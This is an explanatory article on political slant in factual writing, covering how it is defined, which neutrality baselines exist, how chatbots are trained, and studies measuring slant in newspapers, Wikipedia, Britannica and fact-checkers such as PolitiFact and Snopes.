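# Political and Ideological Bias in Factual Claims Written by AI and by People

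## What makes a factual claim politically slanted?

Political slant is a systematic tendency of factual text to favour one political side. Readers have long accused newspapers and encyclopedias of it, and they now also accuse the AI chatbots that many people use to look things up. They may mean that a writer got a figure wrong, left out an awkward one, attached a flattering label to a correct one, or quoted only people who like it. Anyone measuring slant has to distinguish these problems and also define what an unslanted text would look like, which is harder.

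### Facts and values

A truth claim is a statement presented as fact, which evidence could in principle show to be true or false. "The unemployment rate is 4.4%" and "the unemployment rate is 44%" are both truth claims, though the second is false. "Unemployment is too high" is a value judgement, because two people can agree on the rate and still disagree about whether it is too high.

Americans are rather bad at telling statements of fact from statements of opinion, according to *Fact-opinion differentiation*, an analysis of a 2019 survey. Only 26% of respondents recognised that the claim that the Earth is between 5,000 and 10,000 years old is a statement of fact, though a false one. The more respondents favoured one party's politicians over the other's, the more they tended to err by calling their own side's claims fact and the other side's opinion.

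Some claims can't be sorted as either fact or opinion. One item in the survey described a $15 federal minimum wage as "essential for the health of the U.S. economy". The researchers coded it as opinion, and 69% of respondents agreed. Yet the claim is partly open to evidence. Economists can measure what a higher minimum wage does to jobs, prices and incomes, and evidence that it had closed a tenth of small firms would be a reason to give up the claim. But no measurement can settle which of those effects make an economy healthy.

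In *Can the science of well-being be objective?*, the philosopher Anna Alexandrova calls an empirical claim about a cause or correlation a mixed claim if the definition of at least one of its terms presupposes a value judgement. Her example is that unemployment lowers well-being. To test it, a psychologist must first decide whether well-being means good moods, satisfaction with one's life or flourishing. Alexandrova thinks science should keep mixed claims and make rules for their use. Peters replies that little is lost by rewriting them as conditionals. For example, "if a healthy economy is one in which full-time workers stay out of poverty, then it needs a $15 minimum wage" is an ordinary truth claim, and readers who judge an economy by its employment rate can see that they disagree with its definition of a healthy economy. Rewriting claims this way helps to spot slant, because a writer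 who leaves out the "if" clause presents a value as a fact. But political writers leave it out very often, so a researcher who sorts real sentences into facts and values will have to make many judgement calls.

### Four ways to favour a side

False statements are the most obvious form of political slant, but a single one shows little. A reporter who types 44% instead of 4.4% makes whichever party is in government look bad. Such mistakes become politically relevant when they form a directional error, a pattern that helps one side more than the other. A news site whose mistakes hurt governments of both parties equally is unreliable but not politically slanted.

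A report can be slanted by what it selects, even if every statement in it is true. In 2023 a poll asked Germans about the politics of ARD, their largest public broadcaster. The *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung*, a conservative newspaper, reported that only half of respondents found ARD's programmes balanced and that 22% found them left-leaning, and it highlighted the 22% in a subheading. It left out the 19% who found ARD conservative. Both figures it printed were correct, but the German Press Council still reprimanded the paper (Menzner and Leidner, *The Table of Media Bias Elements*, 2026). *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) lists other kinds of selection, including omitting the background that would explain an event, dwelling on a policy's drawbacks while ignoring its benefits, and "nut-picking", which means presenting a group's most extreme members as typical.

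Loaded wording slants claims on a smaller scale. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Koch and Posztos, 2026) highlights two sentences about Ohio's Heartbeat Bill, which Mike DeWine, the state's Republican governor, signed in April 2019. The law bans abortion once doctors can detect cardiac activity in an embryo. Wikipedia's sentence reads "he signed the 'Heartbeat Bill', prohibiting abortions after a fetal heartbeat is detected". Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that the AI company xAI produces with its own language model, has a similar sentence but opens it with "A longstanding pro-life advocate" and adds that detection typically comes at around six weeks of pregnancy.

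Opponents of abortion chose the name "pro-life" for themselves, and "anti-abortion" would identify the same position without praising it. But Grokipedia's opening phrase also supplies a fact missing from Wikipedia's sentence, that DeWine had held this position for years, so even a phrase of about five words combines a choice of wording with a choice of facts. Wikipedia's sentence may not be neutral either. Both encyclopedias use "fetal heartbeat", the term in the bill's name, where Koch and Posztos write "cardiac activity". Their software scored the probability that the author supports conservatives at almost zero for Wikipedia's sentence and almost one for Grokipedia's. That gap looks far too large for so small a difference, and Koch and Posztos warn that the software cannot distinguish taking a side from describing somebody's position.

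Reporters can slant a story by choosing whom to quote. In 2019 Democratic presidential candidates asked to see the full report of Robert Mueller, the special counsel who had investigated Russian interference in the 2016 election. The *Huffington Post* quoted Democratic senator Mark Warner on "any attempt by the Trump Administration to cover up the results". Warner did say this, but quoting him suggests a cover-up to readers without the reporter having to allege one. Fox News, covering the same request, wrote that the candidates "wasted no time" (wording) and mentioned that several were using petitions to collect supporters' email addresses (selection).

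Both articles come from a collection that Fan, White and colleagues (2019) assembled for *In Plain Sight* to find out which of these methods journalists use most. The collection covers 100 events, with one article on each from Fox News, the *New York Times* and the *Huffington Post*. Annotators who did not know which outlet they were reading marked 1,727 passages that might sway a reader's feelings about the people or groups in the story. They attributed this effect to the information in 72% of the passages and to the wording in 28%. Nearly half of the informational passages were in quotations. A program that looks for loaded words would therefore miss most of what the annotators found.

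The counts are less certain than they look. Annotators working alone often marked different passages, and pairs of them settled the final list by discussion. Their own politics also affected their judgments. A liberal annotator, for example, might read the mention of a politician's support for an anti-abortion law as an attack on that politician. To decide such cases, the annotators checked the other two outlets. If one of those had also printed the detail, it was probably relevant rather than slanted.

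### Accurate and slanted at once

The annotators had to compare outlets because this sort of slant lies in the choice among true statements, so checking the statements one at a time will never reveal it. Such slant "can consist entirely of accurate claims", according to *Can RAG-Based QA Stay Neutral?* (Lai, Zou and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took left, centre and right articles on the same events, had a language model answer a question from each article separately, and split the answers into about 71,400 single facts. About 47,000 of these appeared on more than one side. Of the roughly 24,400 that appeared on only one side, an automated procedure labelled about 5,200 as slanted. Since most of the one-sided facts were not labelled as slanted, an omission is not slanted merely because another outlet printed the missing fact.

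Misleading selection of facts can also matter more than lying. Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation* reports that, among Facebook posts about the COVID-19 vaccine, factual but vaccine-sceptical stories had 46 times the overall effect of posts that fact-checkers had flagged as misinformation. Vaccine scepticism differs from party politics, but selected facts can mislead people about either in the same way.

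How much bias people see in a text depends partly on the definition they are given. Wessel, Spinde and colleagues (2026), in *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection*, had 354 Americans rate news articles from a pool of 300 on a six-point scale. The average rating for biased language was 3.77 when the definition concerned word choice and 2.97 when it concerned demeaning labels. Ratings of political bias hardly changed with the definition, differing by at most 0.19 points. When four language models did the same task, their ratings of political bias shifted more, by 0.37 to 0.76 points. This is a practical concern for the many studies that now use an LLM judge, a language model that rates text in place of a person.

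*RCMN* (2026), a scheme for classifying misleading messages, defines a message as misleading to the extent that the interpretation it encourages departs from the one that the evidence and context warrant. This definition covers both true and false statements. It seems right, but applying it still requires someone to decide which interpretation is warranted.

### Neutral compared with what?

Neutrality means not favouring a political side. Every measurement of it needs a baseline, a point that counts as zero slant, and three baselines are in common use.

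One standard of neutrality is equal treatment, which means giving each side the same space and respect and declaring no winner. In *Revive the original neutrality policy*, Wikipedia's co-founder Larry Sanger says he wants the encyclopedia to return to this rule. He quotes his 2002 draft policy, under which an article may not "state, imply, or insinuate that any one side is correct". Another standard is the midpoint of public opinion, which treats the typical citizen's view as neutral. A third is the weight of evidence, which means giving each position as much room and confidence as its evidence deserves. Wikipedia's present policy comes close to this third standard, with published reliable sources standing in for the evidence.

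The three can differ widely. Suppose a city introduces rent control. One party says the law removed no homes from the rental market, and the other says it removed 20%. The median poll respondent guesses 5%, and the best studies agree on 15%. A newspaper gives each party half of an article and adds no verdict, so a reader who splits the difference arrives at 10%.

| Baseline | Where zero lies | Verdict on the article |
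|---|---|---|
| Equal treatment | Half the space for each party | Neutral |
| Midpoint of public opinion | 5 homes in 100 | Slanted towards the second party |
| Weight of evidence | 15 homes in 100 | Slanted towards the first party |

If the editor rewrites the article to report 15 and gives each party's figure one line, it becomes neutral when judged against the evidence, but slanted towards the second party when judged against either of the other two baselines. These judgements differ because people disagree about the purpose of neutrality, not because anyone has miscalculated.

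Treating both sides equally is a problem when one side is wrong. In August 2017 the BBC's *Today* programme interviewed Lord Lawson, a former Conservative chancellor who chaired a climate-sceptic lobby group, and he made false claims about climate change. According to Carbon Brief's *BBC issues internal guidance on how to report climate change*, the BBC apologised, and the regulator Ofcom ruled that the programme had not challenged him sufficiently. British broadcasting rules do not require equal treatment. Ofcom's *Section five*, the part of its code on impartiality, requires "due" impartiality and explains that this does not mean giving every view equal time.

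Researchers use the midpoint of public opinion as a standard of neutrality more often than they defend it. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* that researchers often compare a chatbot's answers with opinion polls, or with the zero point of a political questionnaire, without arguing that either is neutral. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) observe in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that moderates hold a political position too. On factual claims, the public can also be mistaken.

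Sanger raises a serious objection to using the weight of evidence as the standard. Someone must decide which sources are reliable, and people with different worldviews decide differently, so slant enters before anyone writes a sentence. He says, for example, that Wikipedia's editors at first excluded the theory that COVID-19 escaped from a laboratory or labelled it a conspiracy theory, and that mainstream scientists later came to regard it as plausible, though unproven. The example shows that a consensus of approved sources can lag behind the evidence, but not that giving competing views equal space would have served readers better on the age of the Earth.

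The weight of evidence is still the most defensible baseline for truth claims, because a text that compromises with a falsehood misinforms its readers even if it looks fair. It can't serve as the baseline for value judgments. Stray and colleagues separate "is climate change occurring?" from "do you favor carbon taxes?" and apply their definition of neutrality only to questions of the second kind, for which they seek the answer that wins the highest approval from both camps while keeping that approval equal. Claims that mix fact and value need some of both approaches. The choice of baseline now has practical consequences for AI companies, because the White House has required "ideologically neutral" AI from government contractors since July 2025.

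Asking the audience does not settle whether something is slanted either. In a 2018 British poll cited by Menzner and Leidner, 22% of respondents thought the BBC leaned left and 18% thought it leaned right. Among left-wing respondents, 41% saw a right-wing bias and 9% a left-wing one. Among right-wing respondents, 50% saw a left-wing bias and 14% a right-wing one.

The meanings of "left" and "right" also vary by country. Support for universal healthcare is considered left-wing in the United States, but mainstream conservative parties in many European countries support it. Most of the research is American and uses "left" for liberals and Democrats and "right" for conservatives and Republicans. A chatbot that leans left by American measures might look unremarkable in Germany. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) acknowledge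 that their definition of "political" is centred on the United States and that which topics count as political changes over time. The label "centre" on a news outlet is also relative. It means that the outlet falls between other outlets, not that it is neutral.

### How a chatbot comes to state a fact

A chatbot runs on a language model, an AI system trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce text. Developers build a chatbot in two stages. In the first, pretraining, the model predicts what comes next in a stretch of text, and a training program adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual continuation more probable. Repeating this a vast number of times produces a base model, which can continue almost any text in almost any style but has not yet been trained to act as an assistant.

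Post-training turns a base model into an assistant. Developers train the base model further on examples of good answers. People also compare pairs of answers and pick the better one, and developers use these picks to train a reward model, which scores answers. They then adjust the language model until it tends to produce answers that score highly. Some newer methods skip the reward model and train on the comparisons directly. Either way, the preferences of the people who compared the answers end up in the product, and those people may have political leanings they are unaware of. The pretraining text may also be politically slanted.

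Many chatbots can also search the web. A search system fetches relevant pages and adds them to the model's input, a step called retrieval. The model may then condense a dozen articles into a one-paragraph answer, so it has to leave out most of the facts. Lai and colleagues note that the standard training for such systems does not penalise an unbalanced selection of facts, and that users typically see only the finished answer, not the competing accounts behind it.

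A language model picks its words by probability, so it can answer the same question differently each time. Fisher and colleagues point out that a model could be neutral on average and still slanted in a particular reply. A screenshot of one slanted answer is therefore weak evidence that the chatbot is slanted on average.

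## How much slant do journalists and Wikipedia editors put into factual writing?

One loaded headline is weak evidence of a newspaper's slant, just as one screenshot is weak evidence of a chatbot's. Researchers therefore measure a newspaper's slant by counting its words or sources over months of news coverage. These counts are fairly good at showing that some newspapers lean further than others. It is much harder to establish whether the press as a whole leans left, because the answer depends on what counts as neutral.

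### Counting party phrases

In 2005 Republicans in Congress called the federal tax on inherited wealth the "death tax" 365 times and the "estate tax" 46 times. Democrats said "death tax" 35 times and "estate tax" 195 times. Republican staff trained members to say "death tax" because it sounds like a tax that hits everyone. Gentzkow and Shapiro (2010), in *What Drives Media Slant?*, used such differences in wording to measure the slant of 433 American daily newspapers, which together made up 74% of the country's daily circulation.

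Gentzkow and Shapiro used a program to count every two-word and three-word phrase in the 2005 Congressional Record, the transcript of debates, and drop those that newspapers print either constantly or hardly ever. The program then ranked the rest by a chi-squared statistic, which is high when the parties use a phrase at clearly different rates and often enough to make chance an unlikely explanation. They kept the top 500 phrases of each length. Many are recognisable slogans, such as "tax relief" (Republican) and "tax breaks" (Democratic). Others merely reflect what members talked about that year. "Rosa Parks" counts as Democratic and "Grand Ole Opry" as Republican, so a Nashville paper that mentions the Grand Ole Opry in a concert review is scored as very slightly more Republican.

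The next step turns phrase counts into a score. For each phrase *p*, Gentzkow and Shapiro fitted a straight line, *f* = *a*ₚ + *b*ₚ*y*, across the members of Congress. Here *f* is the phrase's share of all the listed phrases a member used, and *y* is George W. Bush's share of the 2004 vote in that member's district or state. A newspaper has no district, so they worked backwards from its phrases to the *y* that fits them best:

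*y* = Σ *b*ₚ(*f*ₚ − *a*ₚ) / Σ *b*ₚ²

Suppose "death tax" makes up 1% of the listed phrases used by members of Congress whose districts gave Bush 40% of the vote, and 3% for members whose districts gave him 60%. On this phrase alone, a newspaper where it makes up 2% would score 0.5, the same as a member from an evenly split district. The formula combines all 1,000 phrases and gives the most weight to those whose use changes most with the district's politics.

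The scores are noisy. When Gentzkow and Shapiro applied the formula to members of Congress, whose districts they knew, the estimates had a correlation of 0.61 with the true values. If the scores are as noisy for newspapers as for politicians, that implies about 37% of the variation in newspapers' scores is real and the rest is noise. The scores also have a correlation of only 0.40 with ratings that readers had given the newspapers on a media website.

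### Readers or owners?

A newspaper might lean one way because its owner does or because its readers do. To separate the two, Gentzkow and Shapiro first checked whether readers prefer papers that share their politics. Within the same local market, papers with a Republican slant sold relatively better in postal districts where more political donors gave to Republicans. They estimated that a typical paper would lose about 18% of its variable profit by moving one standard deviation away from its most profitable slant, though the margin of error is wide.

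Newspapers seem to follow their readers' politics. Where Bush's share of the local vote was 10 points higher, the local newspaper's slant score was about 0.015 higher, or a bit over a third of a standard deviation. Newspapers' influence on voters probably doesn't explain this, because Gentzkow and Shapiro got nearly the same result when they predicted local politics from church attendance in 1972–1998, which a newspaper's slant in 2005 is unlikely to have affected.

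Owners mattered much less than readers' politics. The slant scores of papers with the same owner had a correlation of 0.29, but chains tend to buy papers in similar places. Once Gentzkow and Shapiro controlled for the state and the local vote, the correlation fell to 0.09, which could be chance. Owners' political donations did not predict slant either. Within states, readers' politics explained 22% of the variation in scores and owners explained 4%. Much of the variation in scores is noise, so readers' politics explain more than 22% of the variation in actual slant.

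American reporters are well to the left of the public. Only 7% of Washington correspondents voted for George H. W. Bush in 1992, compared with 37% of voters. Gentzkow and Shapiro doubt that local reporters' views explain much of the difference in slant between papers. Reporters' and editors' salaries come to roughly 10% of a typical paper's variable profit, so an owner who stood to gain 18% by matching readers' tastes could afford to hire different staff. They infer this from owners' incentives, because they had no data on how individual reporters voted. Comparing papers with each other also would not reveal a lean that every newsroom shared.

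The average newspaper scored 0.473, which corresponds to a district that gave Bush 47% of the vote. He had won 51% of the two-party vote nationally. Because the index compares newspapers with one another and not with a standard of unbiased reporting, Gentzkow and Shapiro reject the conclusion that the press leaned slightly left. They estimated that newspapers would have earned the most with an average slant of 0.460, which is slightly further left.

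### Counting think tanks

Phrase counts also miss slant that comes from the choice of whom to quote, where Fan and colleagues' annotators found a lot of it. An earlier study, Groseclose and Milyo's *A Measure of Media Bias* (2005), scored 20 news outlets by the think tanks and campaign groups the outlets cited. Unlike Gentzkow and Shapiro, Groseclose and Milyo claimed to know where the centre was.

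The method uses the voting scores that Americans for Democratic Action, a liberal lobby group, gives to members of Congress. Centrists score about 50 and liberals score higher. If a newspaper cites one think tank twice as often as another, it gets the score of a member of Congress who would cite them in the same proportion. In the model, the probability that a speaker with score *x* cites group *j* is proportional to exp(*a*ⱼ + *b*ⱼ*x*), where *a*ⱼ captures how popular the group is with everybody and *b*ⱼ how much more liberals like it. Each outlet gets the *x* that best fits its citations. The method does not require anyone to decide whether a think tank is liberal, and it does not count a group that a journalist cites only to attack.

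Groseclose and Milyo put the centrist American voter at 50.1, based on average scores in Congress. Eighteen of the 20 outlets scored to the left of that, but all but one fell between the average Democrat and the average Republican in Congress. The *New York Times* resembled the speeches of Joe Lieberman, then a Democratic senator, and the news pages of the *Wall Street Journal* scored as the most liberal. Groseclose and Milyo stress that these scores don't measure accuracy. They think journalists rarely print falsehoods, and that for each falsehood there are hundreds of true facts that only one side would bother to mention.

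The method works only if reporters and politicians choose whom to cite for the same reasons. Nyhan (2012), in *Does the US Media Have a Liberal Bias?*, gives several reasons to doubt that they do. Reporters look for experts, and if more of the recognised experts work at liberal or centrist groups, neutral reporters will look liberal. A reporter covering racism may quote the NAACP, the civil rights organisation, without feeling any need to quote an opponent. Conservative groups may also put more effort into lobbying Congress than into seeking press coverage. The Heritage Foundation lobbies Congress a great deal, and each speech there that cites it makes newspapers look more liberal by comparison.

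Groseclose and Milyo had anticipated the point about experts. They replied that the error could run in either direction, and that controlling for signs of scholarly quality moved the average outlet's score by less than three points. But these signs included job titles such as "fellow" and "economist", which any think tank can give its staff. As Nyhan notes, the Family Research Council, a Christian campaign group, ended up in the same category as the RAND Corporation.

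Other researchers found that the result depends heavily on which years and citations are included. Gasper (2011) reanalysed the same data in four-year windows in *Shifting Ideologies?*, and every outlet he examined looked more moderate or more conservative in the later windows. According to VoxEU, a site where economists summarise research, he also showed that the liberal bias essentially disappears when citations of one group, the National Taxpayers Union, are removed.

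Groseclose defended the scores by saying that they agree with Gentzkow and Shapiro's, but only six outlets appear in both studies. Nyhan calculated a correlation of 0.36 for all six, 0.94 without the *Wall Street Journal* (which Groseclose thought the phrase method had scored wrongly), and −0.90 with the *Journal* included but the *Washington Times* left out. Together, the two methods establish little more than that the *Washington Times* was to the right of the other big papers.

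Even a perfect version of this method would use the midpoint of political opinion as its baseline, so if voters replaced 50 members of Congress, every newspaper would have to change its citations to stay "unbiased". Groseclose and Milyo concede that reporting a representative set of all the relevant facts might be a better ideal for journalists, but they think nobody could measure it.

Holding the facts fixed gives a more direct measure of slant. Groseclose and Milyo describe a study in which John Lott and Kevin Hassett compared headlines about economic statistics, controlling for the statistics themselves. Nine of the ten major papers were more likely to run a negative headline when the president was a Republican. This is better evidence of a leftward lean than a count of think tanks, although it covers only one kind of story.

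### Wikipedia's drift towards the middle

Wikipedia, which has no partisan owner or subscribers to please, requires its volunteer editors to write from a "neutral point of view". They must represent every significant view in proportion to its standing in published sources. As of 2009, the policy included the instruction to "assert facts, including facts about opinions—but do not assert the opinions themselves". For example, an editor may write that the party opposing a tax cut called it reckless, but not that it was reckless.

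In *Is Wikipedia Biased?* (2012), Greenstein and Zhu searched 70,668 articles about American politics for Gentzkow and Shapiro's 1,000 phrases. Only 28,382 of the articles contained any of the phrases, and few contained more than ten. On their scale, a text with none of the phrases scores zero, and a negative score indicates a Democratic slant. The average score was −0.09 in January 2011. Articles on civil rights leaned Democratic (−0.16), articles on trade leaned Republican (0.06), and articles on foreign policy and abortion scored close to zero.

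The average slant of Wikipedia articles was −0.53 in 2002, −0.18 in 2003 and −0.07 in 2010. It moved toward zero mainly because newer articles, which leaned less or leaned the other way, came to outnumber the old ones. Editors' corrections to old articles mattered less, and most of those articles kept roughly the slant they started with. So a reader in 2010 could still find a heavily slanted article, even though Wikipedia was close to neutral on average.

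Greenstein suggested in a Kellogg Insight interview, *Is Wikipedia Biased?* (2012), that the early contributors were disproportionately students with fast campus internet connections. But the 2002 figure of −0.53 is suspicious. The scale is in units of Bush's vote share, with zero at 0.49, so this score corresponds to a member of Congress whose district gave Bush a negative share of the vote, which is impossible. Scores like this can arise when an article contains only one or two of the listed phrases. In late 2002, a volunteer's program called Rambot also added some 30,000 articles on American towns and counties from census tables, with a stock sentence on racial makeup that included the words "African American". That phrase is so strongly Democratic in the index that Gentzkow and Shapiro had to exclude the *Chicago Defender*, a Black newspaper, as an extreme outlier. Greenstein and Zhu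 do not separate the program's articles from those written by people, so some of the early slant may be an artefact.

### Wikipedia against Britannica

*Do Experts or Crowd-Based Models Produce More Bias?* (Greenstein and Zhu, 2018) controls for subject matter by comparing 3,918 Wikipedia articles on American politics with the *Encyclopædia Britannica* articles on the same topics, all from June 2012. It distinguishes an article's slant, which can go in either direction and so cancel out across articles, from its bias, which is the size of that slant regardless of direction.

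| Average per article | Wikipedia | Britannica |
|---|---|---|
| Length in words | 4,113 | 1,778 |
| Listed phrases | 6.1 | 2.0 |
| Slant (negative is Democratic) | −0.06 | −0.02 |
| Bias | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| Bias per 1,000 words | 0.07 | 0.15 |

Both encyclopedias leaned slightly Democratic, and Wikipedia leaned further. The difference was statistically significant in only four of 23 subject areas. Wikipedia was more Democratic on government, civil rights and corporations, and more Republican on immigration. The results held when Greenstein and Zhu kept only the 638 phrases, such as "death tax", that have a natural substitute and dropped those, such as "Saddam Hussein", that don't. The gap therefore reflects wording and not just subject matter.

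Much of Wikipedia's extra bias comes from the length of its articles. A short article may contain none of the listed phrases, and it then scores as perfectly neutral. Among articles of equal length, Wikipedia's extra bias shrinks from 0.074 to 0.023. Greenstein and Zhu also report that Wikipedia is less biased per word, but this result deserves little weight. The index is based on the relative frequency of phrases, so it does not grow in proportion to an article's length, and dividing it by the number of words automatically makes the longer encyclopedia look less biased.

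Heavily revised Wikipedia articles were less biased, but the effect was small. Doubling the number of revisions was associated with a fall in bias of about 0.01, after allowing for length and for the bias of the matching Britannica article. At this rate, closing the average gap of 0.07 through revision alone would take seven doublings, or 128 times as many edits, and the average article already had 1,924. The 2018 finding is therefore consistent with the 2012 finding that revision changes most articles only mildly. The 2018 figures come from a single date, and articles that attract thousands of edits concern famous people and events, so they may differ from obscure ones in other ways.

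### Does Wikipedia speak worse of the right?

The phrase list dates from 2005, so it misses later vocabulary such as "Obamacare", and it can't show how an article treats a particular person. In *Is Wikipedia Politically Biased?*, a report for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, Rozado (2024) measured whether English Wikipedia passages that mention any of 1,628 politically charged terms are positive, neutral or negative in sentiment. The terms include the names of recent American presidents, members of Congress, Supreme Court justices and Western prime ministers.

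One report on Wikipedia found that right-leaning figures tend to appear in more negative passages than left-leaning ones. In *Is Wikipedia Politically Biased?*, a review in the *Signpost*, the newspaper of Wikipedia's editors, Bayer (2024) says the report offers ample quantitative evidence for a lean that it describes as "mild to moderate".

The evidence shows a difference in sentiment, which is not quite the same as slant. In 2024 a jury convicted Bob Menendez, a Democratic senator, of taking bribes. Any accurate article about him must contain negative sentences, and adding praise to balance them would make it worse. If the right-leaning people on Rozado's list had been involved in more scandals or lost more court cases than the left-leaning people, a neutral encyclopedia would produce the gap he found. The gap would understate the slant if they had been involved in fewer. Sentiment scores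 also don't reflect scandals that an article leaves out.

This objection offers an innocent explanation for Rozado's result but does not prove it. Rozado's summary in City Journal presents the gap as a failure to meet Wikipedia's neutrality policy, which his measurement cannot establish. A better test would hold the facts fixed, as Lott and Hassett did. It could compare how Wikipedia describes Democrats and Republicans convicted of similar crimes.

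### Which outlets may Wikipedia cite?

Wikipedia's editors may not do original research, so what an article can report depends on which publications they accept. They argue over outlets one at a time and record the results in a public list. In 2017 they ruled that the *Daily Mail*, a right-wing British tabloid, was generally unreliable and barred it from most uses. By 2025 they had rated CNN and the *New York Times* as generally reliable, and Fox News as generally unreliable on politics and science, though not on other subjects.

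Conservatives see Wikipedia's source ratings as the main way slant gets in. In 2025 Sanger called for Wikipedia to abolish its source blacklists. That October Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate's commerce committee, wrote to the Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts the site, to complain of left-wing bias and of the source ratings in particular. The same month, Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia as a rival.

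Wikipedia editors reply that they judge an outlet's record of accuracy and correction, not its politics, and that the rules explicitly allow sources with a point of view. They rate the *Wall Street Journal* as reliable and list Occupy Democrats, a left-wing site, among the sources to avoid. They can also point to Fox, which paid $787.5 million in 2023 to settle a lawsuit over its broadcasts of false claims that a company's voting machines had rigged the 2020 election.

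Counting how many outlets on each side have been rated unreliable can't show whether the ratings are fair, because the two sides' outlets may not be equally accurate. It would help to know whether editors give similar ratings to left-wing and right-wing outlets that have similar error rates. But even fair ratings would leave a problem of selection, because outlets differ in which facts they report. In March 2002 the *Washington Times* reported that Congress had set aside $304,000 to restore opera houses, and none of the other 19 outlets in Groseclose and Milyo's sample mentioned it. Three outlets on the left of the sample reported facts about tax audits of the working poor that those at the centre and on the right ignored. All of these facts were true, and an encyclopedia that excluded either group of outlets, even for good reasons, would lose some of them.

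In November 2025, Wikipedia co-founder Jimmy Wales criticised the article "Gaza genocide" for stating as fact that Israel was committing genocide. He wanted it to attribute that view to those who hold it. Many editors replied that most of the relevant scholars had reached this conclusion, so attributing it would make it look more doubtful than it was. Both sides appealed to Wikipedia's neutrality policy, which requires editors to state facts and attribute opinions but is of limited help when they disagree about whether a claim is fact or opinion.

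## Do human fact-checkers favour one side?

Fact-checkers are journalists who investigate statements by public figures and publish a verdict on each. Many American conservatives think the verdicts favour Democrats. In January 2025, Meta cited "too much political bias" when it dropped the fact-checkers it had been using on Facebook and Instagram (Andreottola and Louis-Sidois, *Why Us and not Them?*, 2025).

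### Choosing a claim and judging it

A fact-checker can favour a party by choosing which claims to check (selection bias) or by rating them unfairly (verdict bias). PolitiFact, the largest American fact-checking organisation, decides what to check by asking whether a statement contains a verifiable fact, leaves a misleading impression, is significant and is likely to spread (Markowitz, Levine and colleagues, 2023, *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers*). These questions leave editors a lot of discretion. PolitiFact then rates the statement on a six-step scale from "true" through "half true" to "pants on fire".

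Critics usually point to the totals for each party. From January 2009 to January 2013, PolitiFact checked about 2,200 statements by Republicans and 1,200 by Democrats. Andreottola and Louis-Sidois classify 69% of the Republican statements and 56% of the Democratic ones as false, but they count statements rated "half true" as false.

An invented example shows why such figures settle little. Suppose the Farmers' Party and the City Party each make 1,000 checkable statements in a year. A fact-checker examines 100 from each party, and rates 60 of the Farmers' statements and 40 of the City Party's as false. At least three different situations would produce those ratings (the Farmers' figure comes first in each cell):

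| Situation | False among all 1,000 | False among the 100 checked | Rated false |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parties differ in accuracy | 600 and 400 | 60 and 40 | 60 and 40 |
| The selection is lopsided | 500 and 500 | 60 and 40 | 60 and 40 |
| The verdicts are unfair | 500 and 500 | 50 and 50 | 60 and 40 |

When the selection is lopsided, the parties are equally accurate and every rating is correct, but the fact-checker picks more false statements from the Farmers than from the City Party. The reason may be political, or it may be that the Farmers' false statements are about immigration, a topic readers write in about, while the City Party's are about sewage. When the verdicts are unfair, the fact-checker picks evenly from both parties but rates ten true Farmers' statements as false and ten false City Party statements as true.

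Readers see only the last column, which is the same in all three cases. Equal ratings would not prove fairness either. If the Farmers were less accurate, an editor who wanted to look balanced could choose statements so that each party had 50 false ratings.

### Are political facts clear enough to rate?

Some critics object to the ratings regardless of which party they help. In *The Epistemology of Fact Checking*, Uscinski and Butler (2013) complain that fact-checkers treat a statement containing several facts as a single fact. For example, "My opponent raised taxes nine times and cost the state 4,000 jobs" combines a count that anyone can look up with a causal claim that economists might dispute, but a single rating has to cover both. They also object to rating predictions as accurate or inaccurate before the events happen. They think both habits come from assuming that facts are unambiguous,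 which leaves no room for honest political disagreement about them.

Amazeen (2015) replied in *Revisiting the Epistemology of Fact-Checking* that Uscinski and Butler overgeneralise and support some of their complaints with anecdotes instead of numbers. She presented data from a study in which fact-checkers reached highly consistent verdicts, and argued that fact-checking is needed as long as politicians practise unambiguous deception.

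Uscinski (2015), in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking (Is Still Naïve)*, answered that fact-checkers who share a political bias would also agree with each other. This is correct, and it limits what studies of agreement can establish. Agreement still matters, because when two fact-checkers contradict each other about the same claim, at least one of them is wrong. The complaint about compound statements is also sound, but it is a better argument against one-word ratings than against fact-checking. A fact-checker could confirm the nine tax rises and explain separately why the job losses are disputed.

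### How often do fact-checkers agree?

Lim (2018), in *Checking how fact-checkers check*, compared PolitiFact with the *Washington Post*'s Fact Checker, which awards one to four "Pinocchios" for misleading statements. PolitiFact had checked 1,178 statements by candidates in the 2016 presidential race, and the *Post* had checked 325. Only 77 statements appeared in both sets. The two gave the same rating to 49 of these (64%) and close ratings to another 22. They agreed fairly well on obvious truths and outright falsehoods, but much less on statements in the "half true" to "mostly false" range.

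Poynter (2017), a journalism institute, pointed out that none of the matched statements in Lim's study had received "completely opposite" ratings, although an earlier draft of the paper reported that 20% had. That draft led to headlines that fact-checkers can't agree on what is true. Lim had cut each scale in half, so a "half true" from PolitiFact and three Pinocchios from the *Post* counted as opposites although they are neighbouring ratings. The high consistency Amazeen found also depended on a choice of scale, since her study treated every degree of inaccuracy as the same.

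The disagreements in the middle of the scale still matter. A biased editor could hardly rate a plain truth "pants on fire", but could easily rate one party's claim "half true" and the other party's equally misleading claim "mostly false". An overall agreement rate does not show whether this happens, so researchers would have to check whether one organisation is consistently harsher than another on one party's claims.

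Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *"Fact-checking" fact checkers*, compared many more verdicts. They used software to match 11,639 articles from Snopes, a site that began by debunking internet rumours, with 10,710 from PolitiFact, all published between January 2016 and August 2022. They found 749 Snopes claims with a match in PolitiFact. The two organisations gave identical ratings to 521 of them (69.6%), and Lee and colleagues read the other 228 to find out why the ratings differed.

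| Reason for different ratings | Claims |
|---|---|
| Snopes uses extra categories, such as "satire" | 98 |
| The checkers focused on different parts of the claim | 59 |
| The claims were not really the same | 57 |
| Snopes said "unproven" and PolitiFact said "false", for example after checking later | 13 |
| The checkers contradicted each other | 1 |

The one contradiction was over whether Ben Carson, a Republican, was talking about illegal immigrants when he wrote that "anyone" caught in voter fraud should be deported and lose their citizenship. Snopes rated this claim "mostly true" because it thought "anyone" meant immigrants, while PolitiFact rated it "mostly false" because it thought the word could mean any American.

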